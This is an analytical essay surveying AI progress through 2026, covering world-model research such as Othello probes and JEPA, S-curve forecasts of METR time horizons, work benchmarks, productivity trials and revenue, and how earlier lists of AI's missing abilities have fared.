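A narrower version of Brooks's view, that a system learns how things slip, bend and collide only by handling them, is still plausible. The people in the benchmark succeeded at 64% of the precision tasks, compared with Astra's 4%, even though they worked through virtual-reality equipment and presumably couldn't feel the objects. They had each practiced for over a thousand hours in the simulator, after a lifetime of using their hands. Zhang and colleagues caution that Astra's failures could also come from poor perception or from how they connected it to the arms. And if GPT-6.2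 Astra doubled its predecessor's score on real tasks without practicing on robots, much of this knowledge may not require a body.

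## World models

A person can tell that a glass will slide off a tilted tray without testing it. Researchers who think AI lacks this foresight often say it needs a world model, but the term has at least three meanings. Some use it for a representation of a situation inside a language model, such as the position of the pieces in a game. Others use it for a learned simulator that predicts what an action will do, so that a system can plan. Several companies also use it for video generators that create scenes a viewer can move through.

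Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of world models, uses the term to mean a learned simulator. The slides for his 2026 lecture *World Models* list video generation systems among the things that world models should not be. World Labs, the company of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, sells a video generation system as a world model. TMTPost complained in its October 2026 article *李飞飞不等了* that people overuse the term. Because the term has so many meanings, "it lacks a world model" can describe almost anything that AI still can't do.

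### Reading the board from inside a network

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) defines a language model as containing a world model if researchers can recover some fact about the situation from the network's internal numbers and the network uses that fact to make its predictions.

The classic test of both conditions uses the board game Othello, in which players flip the opponent's discs to their own color by trapping them in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of "words", one for each square where a player had put a disc, without the rules or any indication that the squares form a board. On new games, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with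 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this result, because a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained small separate networks, called probes, to read the state of each square from the main network's internal numbers. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network.

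A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether the network used its internal board. They adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed color, then let the network continue. If the network was using the board, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the altered board. Measured against those moves, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, which the network can't have seen in training.

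Later work strengthened the result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that they could control its moves by adding and subtracting vectors. Simple probes had failed in the first study because they were trained to detect black and white discs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found the board layout in all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

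### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a model's legal moves are weak evidence that it has a world model. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are almost never full.

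"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024) describes networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, a map of 4,580 intersections. Nearly all of the networks' next turns were legal, and the one trained on shortest routes usually found the shortest route. But the networks often treated two trips that reached the same corner differently, even though both should allow the same next turns. A map reconstructed from one network's routes had impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist.

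The problem showed when the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of the turns with random legal ones. The shortest-route network's share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%. Its training trips averaged about 40 turns, and about a third of trips that long would include at least one detour, so the network must have failed on nearly every trip that had one.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same networks two years later and found that they differed greatly.

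| Training trips | Intersections readable from the network | Streets readable | Valid trips, 1% detours | Valid trips, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 69% | 0% |
| Near-shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 52% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99% | 74% |

The network trained on random wandering had an accurate map and used it. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the position encoded in the network to a corner next to the destination, it usually made the correct turn from the new corner. The map with the flyovers had been produced from this same network's routes, but the network made those mistakes because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long trips far from the destination the signal for the true position weakens, so the pattern for another intersection can take over. When the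 researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Vafa and colleagues were therefore wrong about their best network but right about the other two, and right that a network can give good directions even when its internal map is wrong. The training data seems to matter most. Training only on efficient routes does little to make a network learn the side streets. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games coped with forced moves and one trained on championship games failed immediately.

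A model can also predict accurately without learning the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planets until it predicted their positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little more to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search instead found a different nonsensical formula for each of five groups of solar systems, including the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of the planet's mass.

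These are all small networks trained on one kind of data. For ordinary language models, the best recent evidence comes from a study of stories. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short narratives in which characters move objects around, then asked where one object ended up. People's accuracy fell from 87% with one object in one place to 65% with three objects moving among three places. Two open models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty, and a model with 410 million parameters did about as well as people. Giving the objects nonsense names made little difference, so the models weren't guessing from where things usually go.

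Language models may not keep a running picture of the scene. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), models tend to gather the relevant sentences and work out an object's state when asked about it. That is enough to answer questions about a story, but it may not be enough for a robot, which has to notice problems nobody has asked about.

### Predicting the outcome instead of the picture

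While at Meta, LeCun set out his alternative in a position paper (LeCun, 2022). In his design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores those results. A short-term memory stores the states, and a configurator sets up the other five modules for the task.

The world model is the hard part, because most of what happens in a video is unpredictable and irrelevant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of every leaf on the trees. A network that must predict every pixel uses some of its capacity on the leaves, and it tends to produce a blur when the outcome is uncertain.

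LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary instead. An encoder E turns the present scene x and the next scene y into lists of numbers, and a predictor P tries to get from one list to the other, given an action a:

prediction error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

The encoder can reduce this error by leaving out the leaves. It could also eliminate the error by giving every scene the same list, but then the list would contain no information about the scene. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to require each number in the list to vary from scene to scene and to be as independent of the others as possible.

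To plan, the system starts from its summary s₀ of the present and applies the predictor repeatedly:

s₁ = P(s₀, a₁), s₂ = P(s₁, a₂), and so on up to sₙ

LeCun's proposed system searches for the actions a₁ to aₙ that bring the predicted final state, sₙ, closest to a summary of the goal, with penalties for unsafe states along the way. It then takes the first action, observes the new state and repeats the search. For long tasks, LeCun wants several layers of prediction. For example, someone planning a trip from a New York office to Paris first plans to get to an airport, then to find a taxi to take them there, and then works out how to get to the street.

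### Robot arms and Minecraft

Assran, Bardes and colleagues tested the idea on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having it predict summaries of the missing parts. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video and used it to control arms in two laboratories where they had collected no data. The arms always reached the target position. They grasped a cup 65% of the time and a box 25%, and moved a cup to a new place 80% of the time and a box 65%.

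That is a respectable result for a system with no practice on these tasks. But the researchers gave it pictures of each subgoal, so people did the higher-level planning that LeCun wants the system to do.

Dreamer, a series of game-playing agents, practices inside a learned simulator by reinforcement learning instead of searching for a plan at each step. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Dreamer 3 was the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. It needed up to 100 million steps in the real game. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned only from recordings and never played the game during training. It was the first agent to collect any diamonds this way, and it used a hundredth as much data as OpenAI's earlier agent. Collecting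 a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Dreamer 4 also undermines LeCun's sharp distinction between simulators and video generators. Its simulator generates images, fast enough on one graphics processor for a person to play in them, and an agent can still learn from it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a much wider variety of scenes from real video and games. But Hafner and colleagues point out that models of this type struggle with the exact physics of objects and often need many processors to simulate one scene in real time. Their usefulness for training agents seems to be limited more by their accuracy and computing needs, which may improve, than by the fact that they generate images.

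### What appeared in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion. In March 2026 he and his collaborators published LeWorldModel, a JEPA with a simpler way to guard against collapse, which is to push the summaries toward a bell-shaped distribution spread equally in every direction. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from his circle in late May supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models are still brittle.

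No product has followed. In September, Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The generators are closer to market. The same month, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) announced a model that makes videos up to a minute long with exact camera control and rebuilds real places in 3D from a few photographs. World Labs says such models can help robots plan, but the model's main uses so far are images and film effects.

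### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models have a market but will "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. His argument in his 2026 slides starts from the amount of data. A language model trains on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves, carrying two million bytes a second, have delivered about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has therefore taken in more data than the largest chatbot, with almost none of it coming from language.

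The arithmetic is right, but it counts bytes rather than information. One moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, and JEPA is built on the assumption that most of the detail isn't worth predicting. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than sixty times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it grasped a box in a quarter of its attempts. Hours of video alone don't explain the difference, which must lie in how children learn or in the fact that they act on the world while they watch it.

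He also argues that agents built on language models go straight from a situation to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". This was a fair description of a chatbot in 2022, but a reasoning model can write out the consequences of several options and compare them. GPT-6 Astra played most levels of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person, which is hard to do without predicting a move's effects. In July 2026, LeCun called language models "completely useless" on real signals such as video from sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. Two months later, Astra was moving robot arms using camera images. It was slow and performed badly, but did slightly better overall than the best specialized model in simulation.

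LeCun had already counted mathematics among the things language models can do, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute him. He asks why the same systems can't clear a dinner table on the first try, as any ten-year-old can, or learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can. Machines do still fall short at both tasks. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but they needed vastly more practice than a teenager does, and no car can yet drive everywhere a person can. Robots that clean kitchens are still in the laboratory.

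These failures are evidence that something is missing, but they don't show that JEPA is the remedy, because no JEPA system can drive or clear a table either. To show that the missing piece is a learned simulator, LeCun needs a case where a system with one succeeds and a comparable system without one fails.

### Has this ingredient arrived?

| Meaning | First demonstration | Reliable performance | General release | Before | After |
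|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation inside a language model | October 2022, on Othello | 2024, for short stories | None of its own, since it comes with pretraining | 26% of squares misread in an untrained network | 1.7% |
| Learned simulator that guides actions | By 2018 in simple games; June 2025 for V-JEPA 2's robot arms | Not yet | June 2025, as code for researchers | No Minecraft diamonds from recordings alone | The first ones, in September 2025 |

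Language models now have internal representations of the world, although these are patchy and depend on the training data. They came with ordinary next-word training, so nobody can separate their effect on usefulness from that of better pretraining in general. Learned simulators work in games and in a few robot experiments, but they have had no visible effect on what most people can get done with AI. The $1.03 billion of investment reflects investors' hopes and is not evidence of usefulness.

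LeCun's example suggests a test that both sides could accept. Developers would put their systems on identical robots in twenty unfamiliar homes. Each robot would clear the table and load the dishwasher with no practice on that job and no remote help, and ten-year-olds would do the same job for comparison. Before some actions, the system would also choose which of several pictures showed what was about to happen, such as a stack of plates standing or falling. A JEPA could pick the picture closest to its prediction, and a language model could answer directly.

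If a system built on a language model matched the children, LeCun would be wrong that such models are a dead end in the physical world. He would be right if a JEPA system matched them and language models given the same robot data did not. The successful system might combine the two, with a language model choosing the goals and a learned simulator checking the movements. The developers should then retest the robot in the same kitchens with the simulator switched off.

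## Whether the arrivals show up in overall trends and in the economy

Between 2020 and 2025, developers got language models to follow instructions, read pictures, use tools and reason at length. A single exponential fits the growth in METR's time horizon over those years very well. Either these ingredients mattered less than people thought, or they happened to arrive at intervals that kept the trend smooth.

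Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue for the timing in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and base a forecast on that timing. Events in 2026 have tested the forecast.

### Two S-curves that can pass for an exponential

An S-curve grows exponentially at first, reaches a turning point halfway to its ceiling, and then levels off. Ge and colleagues treat a model's time horizon as the product of two such curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

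h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

b(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂) and r(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂)

Here h is the time horizon of a model released on date d, b is the quality of base models at that date, and r is the quality of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. The function σ is the S-shaped function from METR's formula. The researchers estimated the six Greek-letter constants from METR's data. They multiply the two parts because reasoning is useless without a strong base model but adds a lot to one.

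An invented example shows how this can look like one steady trend:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Multiplier from reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 9 | 10 |
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.7 | 16.2 | 32 | 64 | 90 | 100 |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude in year 6 that capability doubles every year, and would be wrong by year 7.

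The turning points estimated from METR's data are November 21, 2024 for base models, ten weeks after o1-preview was released, and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026, then flattens unless researchers find another breakthrough as big as reasoning.

The evidence for this was limited. The data covered 15 models, eight without reasoning and seven with it. The newest was from November 2025, so the second turning point was more than six months after the last observation. An S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it turns, so data from before then are of little use for estimating its ceiling.

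Ge and colleagues also judged each formula on the same data they had fitted it to. The average squared error was 204 for the two S-curves, 340 for METR's simple exponential and only 27 for a single S-curve with no separate reasoning part. They warn that these numbers aren't strictly comparable, because they fitted the formulas in different ways, but the numbers give no support for splitting capability into two parts. Squared errors in raw time also give nearly all the weight to the newest models, since missing a three-hour horizon by 10% counts far more than getting GPT-2's two seconds completely wrong.

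Another problem with their theorem is that it covers only a pure product of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points, whose percentage growth rate can only fall. With three curves, growth starts at three times the rate of a single curve, then falls to about twice that rate after the first turning point, to about the single-curve rate after the second, and to zero after the third. But growth in METR's time horizons sped up after 2024. The researchers' fitted formula allows for this only because it includes a "1 +" that the theorem leaves out.

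### After the predicted turning point

The single S-curve already looked doubtful when the preprint appeared in February 2026. Its turning point was June 2025, when the longest horizon was a little under two hours. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, so this one should level off below four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and about 12 for Opus 4.6, from the same month as the preprint. Even the low end of METR's range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above the curve's ceiling.

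The two-part version lasted a few months longer. Extending METR's seven-month doubling from o3's 110 minutes gives a time horizon of about eight hours in early July 2026. Under the two-part version, the base part should have been nearly flat by then, and the reasoning part could at most double after its inflection point, so horizons should never get much past 16 hours. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, according to The Information's account of METR's November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

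The numbers from before and after June aren't on quite the same scale. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). The November version added much longer tasks, many with estimated rather than measured times. An error in those estimated times could change Astra's horizon substantially, but only a large error could hide a plateau.

Ge and colleagues said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that new breakthroughs could keep growth going. That is fair, but it makes their account hard to refute, because anyone can attribute continued growth to an ingredient that nobody had counted. But they also make a separate claim about base models, which can be tested with data OpenAI has released.

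*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity, where lower is better, of the base models behind 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

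So Ge and colleagues were right about the plateau. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the progress in those years came from post-training. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Ge and colleagues were wrong about what came next, because base models then began improving again, which an S-curve can't do once it has leveled off.

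It is unclear whether this is a lasting change in the trend or a one-time jump. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model of March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If so, the steep part of the line reflects delayed gains arriving together, and the old rate is a poor baseline because it includes the failures. This seems at least as likely as a lasting sevenfold speedup. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the line's shape may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test sample is small.

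Epoch's index and a similar one from METR show no matching break in 2026. METR suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they turn extra output into better answers, which could hide a gain in the base model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis.

Pretraining and post-training both seem to matter for open-weight models. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity still improve 52% as fast (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) as the best open-weight models overall. The result may not apply to closed models.

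An ingredient can also arrive at different companies at different times, which makes its effect harder to see in trends for the whole field. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought that AI's own research work probably explained most of Anthropic's roughly twofold speedup since October 2025, which it put at between 1.3 and 3 times. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. Each company's progress sped up about twofold once, OpenAI's in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If a late arrival explains Anthropic's speedup, its progress should then continue at a steady pace, whereas it should keep speeding up if AI is improving AI.

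### Benchmarks of paid work

On tests of usefulness, the results depend heavily on how tidy the work is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three benchmarks for Epoch AI in February, one of them the Remote Labor Index. These are the other two:

| | GDPval (OpenAI) | APEX-Agents (Mercor) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, in investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
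| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Materials | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI checks the answer against a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% |

A typical GDPval task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to that of professionals 60% of the time and rated the two equal 14% of the time, for a total of 74%. If models could do three quarters of day-long office tasks as well as professionals, the effect ought to be visible somewhere in overall trends or the economy.

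But people seldom get work the way both benchmarks present it, with one fixed set of instructions, no chance to ask what the client wants, and no connection to the company's policies and plans. About 5% of GDPval tasks ask for an analysis of a period that is now in the past, so a model may be able to look up what happened. Some of Mercor's choices bias scores downward. It selected tasks that models found hard, and its scaffold gives them 79 tools to manage, many of them clumsy wrappers for software that models already know how to use. Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful in practice as scores rise, but as help with separate tasks. Even if models scored perfectly, people would mostly shift from doing the work to delegating and checking it.

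A later test supports them. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two best models on Epoch's capability index.

OpenAI and Google have also published estimates of how long a task their models can complete inside the company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these estimates with task lengths that other forecasters had extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes by OpenAI's estimate and 9 minutes by Google's.

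Part of that gap, a factor of 33 or 41, may exist because the estimates are based on different people's working times. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so if OpenAI and Google used their own staff's times, that difference would explain much of the gap. Naam also mentions the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone.

### Do experienced programmers work faster?

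METR's best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), directly measured how AI affected the speed of 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It made them 19% slower, but afterward they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

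METR started a second trial in August 2025. Among programmers who had taken part before, tasks with AI now took 18% less time, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, they took 4% less time, with a range that also included no change. Many programmers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most.

The change from 19% slower to perhaps 18% faster fits the arrival of usable coding agents during 2025, but the ranges are wide. The trial's main lesson may be that nobody can run a clean experiment on a tool once people refuse to work without it. The first trial also gives reason to doubt surveys of time saved, since the programmers were wrong even about whether they had sped up or slowed down.

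### Revenue and users

Revenue doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of time saved. The OpenAI figures below come from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, and the Anthropic figures from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. All the figures are annualized, so each is roughly a month's revenue times twelve.

| End of | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined growth in the year | What reached the public that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
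| 2023 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | – | Function calling, code execution, image reading |
| 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | 3.3-fold | Reasoning models, the first screen control |
| 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | 4.1-fold | Coding agents, research agents |

The clearest jump came before the table's second row, when OpenAI's revenue grew some seventyfold in the year after ChatGPT, from only about $28 million in all of 2022. Nothing since has had a comparable effect on a company's total revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $3.4 billion in mid-2024 and $10 billion in mid-2025. It grew by about 75% in the second half of 2024, which included o1's release, by two thirds in the first half of 2025 and by 100% in the second half. The faster growth in late 2025 coincided with coding agents and much better models, and Todd's figures showed the leading companies' total revenue growth speeding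 up again in early 2026. Even sustaining fourfold growth may have required new ingredients.

User numbers grew even more smoothly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025, so each doubling took six to nine months. o1 came out during the fastest doubling, but hardly anyone was choosing reasoning models at the time. One of the sharpest spurts came in the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT got a new image generator and Altman announced a million new users in an hour. People mostly used the generator to turn family photographs into cartoons, and no critic had called that ability necessary for AGI.

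### Output and productivity

The effect of using AI is hard to find in the US economy as a whole. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centers has raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The first figure is modest for the size of the boom because most of the money is spent on imports. Both gains come from investment in AI and the rise in AI shares, not from work that AI does. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

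The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years. Coding agents and reasoning models spread widely during those two years, but productivity growth did not jump.

An ingredient could have doubled the usefulness of AI overnight in 2025 without a noticeable change in US productivity growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $29 billion a year at the end of 2025, while US output was about $30 trillion. Even if all their customers were American and got benefits worth three times what they paid, those benefits would equal about 0.3% of output. Annual productivity growth often moves by more than that for reasons unconnected with AI.

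### Why there has been no jump so far

Weak early versions explain much of the delay between a first demonstration and wide use. OpenAI's Operator failed at most short tasks, and plugins often saved no time. But this explains less each year. It can't easily explain why models that complete week-long programming tasks in late 2026 have so little effect on economic output.

The usual explanation for that is slow adoption. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how American factories took about forty years from the first power stations to get large gains from electricity, because owners first had to rebuild them around small motors. The AI laboratories are a useful check on this explanation. They are eager to use their own models and know them better than anyone, so if adoption were the only obstacle, their research should have sped up enormously.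 METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has about doubled, though the cause is in doubt. In October, Google reported no significant overall speedup, even though AI was already writing most of its production code.

The laboratories therefore point to gaps in what the models can do. Suppose a consultant spends a fifth of the working year on self-contained tasks like those in GDPval, each taking seven hours. A model does 74% of them acceptably, and the consultant spends an hour checking each result and redoes the failures from scratch. Those tasks now take about 40% of the time they did, but the whole job takes only 12% less time, because the rest of the year goes on meetings, judgment and finding out what the client wants, which the model doesn't speed up.

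Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan combine the last two explanations in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They agree that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but they think people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks whose results a computer can check and its abilities in open-ended work. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. On this view, another ingredient would improve the models without much changing the economy's pace, so they focus on reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

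The record since 2022 fits this well, except in programming. Programmers changed how they worked within about a year of getting good coding agents, as Claude Code's rapid growth showed. Kapoor and colleagues can argue that programming is unusually easy to check and undo, so the case shows how far other work has to go. Their opponents can take it as evidence that institutions move fast once a tool is good enough.

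Those who think the jump is still to come rely mainly on the remaining gaps. Most of the gain may come only when the last gap is closed, as in the example of the job with twenty steps. They can also argue that Aschenbrenner's remote worker would avoid much of the delay in adoption. Both arguments could hold whether or not the present data show a jump, so the evidence of the past four years neither counts against them nor supports them.

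The economy could also see something like a jump without any missing ingredient arriving. If the two companies' revenue kept growing fourfold a year, it would rise from 0.1% of US output at the end of 2025 to about 6% at the end of 2028. Growth usually slows long before a business gets that large. If it didn't, most of the effect would arrive within a year or so, and economists would see a sudden break even though the companies' growth rate had not changed.

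## How well the forecasts of missing ingredients have done

A list of missing ingredients is a fairer test than a famous quotation, because its author committed to every item before anyone knew which ones developers would supply. People remember the critic who said AI would never do something a year before it did, but rarely the one who correctly predicted that chatbots would still be making things up the next year. Four well-known lists date from between 2016 and 2025.

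### Two lists from before the first GPT

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) drew their ingredients from research on the human mind. Infants seem to know that objects are solid and don't vanish, and that other people have goals. A child watching an expert play a new video game can therefore guess which objects are good or bad before playing it. The other ingredients concern how people learn from so little data and act so quickly on what they learn.

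Lake and colleagues thought neural networks might gain these abilities, either from built-in structure or from experience with related tasks. They expected future networks to look very different.

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, named ten limits of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, and argued that reaching AGI would also require other techniques, above all symbolic ones. He thought many of the limits came from a failure he had found in 1997. He had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even ones. They could copy some even numbers they hadn't seen but failed on every odd one, for example giving 14 for 15. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, and the networks never learned that the last digit could be 1.

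The verdicts here and in the next two tables are rough judgments.

| List | Ingredient or limit | Status in December 2026 | Did it come by the author's route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Intuitive physics | Partly supplied: good on written questions, clumsy with real objects | Yes, learned from experience |
| Lake | Intuitive psychology | Supplied, for written questions | Yes, learned from text |
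| Lake | Causal models | Partly supplied: good explanations, but accurate predictions can hide a wrong law | Partly |
| Lake | Combining known parts in new ways | Supplied | Yes, learned through practice |
| Lake | Learning to learn | Partly supplied: within a prompt, but not lastingly | Yes, learned in pretraining |
| Lake | Fast shortcuts for slow reasoning | Partly supplied: quick on text, too slow for most robots | Roughly |
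| Marcus | Needs too much data | Partly supplied | No, pretraining did it |
| Marcus | Transfers little to new situations | Partly supplied: new games yes, new kitchens no | No |
| Marcus | Can't handle nested structure | Supplied | Mostly no |
| Marcus | Weak at open-ended inference | Supplied, for text | No |
| Marcus | Opaque | Still lacking | – |
| Marcus | Can't take in prior knowledge | Supplied: users put it in the prompt | No |
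| Marcus | Confuses cause with correlation | Partly supplied | No |
| Marcus | Assumes a stable world | Partly supplied: search finds new facts, but the weights stay fixed | Partly, through tools |
| Marcus | Can't be fully trusted | Still lacking | – |
| Marcus | Hard to engineer with | Partly supplied: many products, few guarantees | Partly, through automatic checks |

Marcus did worst when he explained why something was out of reach. He complained that networks couldn't learn an idea from a definition, such as "schmister", a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Two years later, people were already admiring GPT-3's ability to use a made-up word in a new sentence. He also wrote that no training set would provide the answer to how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, but the internet turned out to be one that did. The objection that networks need too much data is still half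 right, because a model can learn a new word from one sentence only after training on trillions of others.

Marcus's best item is the ninth, that the answers can't be fully trusted. In one experiment he cited, adding a single distracting sentence to passages such as one about the Super Bowl lowered the average accuracy of 16 reading systems from 75% to 36%. The same weakness was smaller but still present seven years later, when irrelevant remarks like Apple's one about small kiwis lowered GPT-4o's score by about a third.

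### What an optimist thought was missing

Aschenbrenner also listed missing ingredients in June 2024, but he expected developers to supply all of them quickly and cheaply. He called this "unhobbling" because he thought models already had most of the raw ability.

| Gap in 2024 | Status in December 2026 | Did it come by his route? |
|---|---|---|
| Models don't think before they answer | Supplied | Yes, through reinforcement learning |
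| They can't use a computer | Partly supplied: good on short tasks, unreliable on long ones | Yes, through models that read images |
| They can't work alone for days | Partly supplied: week-long programming tasks, but few freelance projects | Yes, through longer reasoning |
| They don't know the user's company or work | Partly supplied | Partly, through longer inputs |
| They have no long-term memory | Still lacking, unless notes count | – |

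The first row is the best forecast on any of the four lists. Aschenbrenner guessed in *Situational Awareness* that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and correct its errors, and OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. He also asked what a model could do with millions of tokens of thought instead of hundreds. The mathematical results of October 2026 each took on the order of millions. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls Aschenbrenner's forecasting method "unusually well calibrated".

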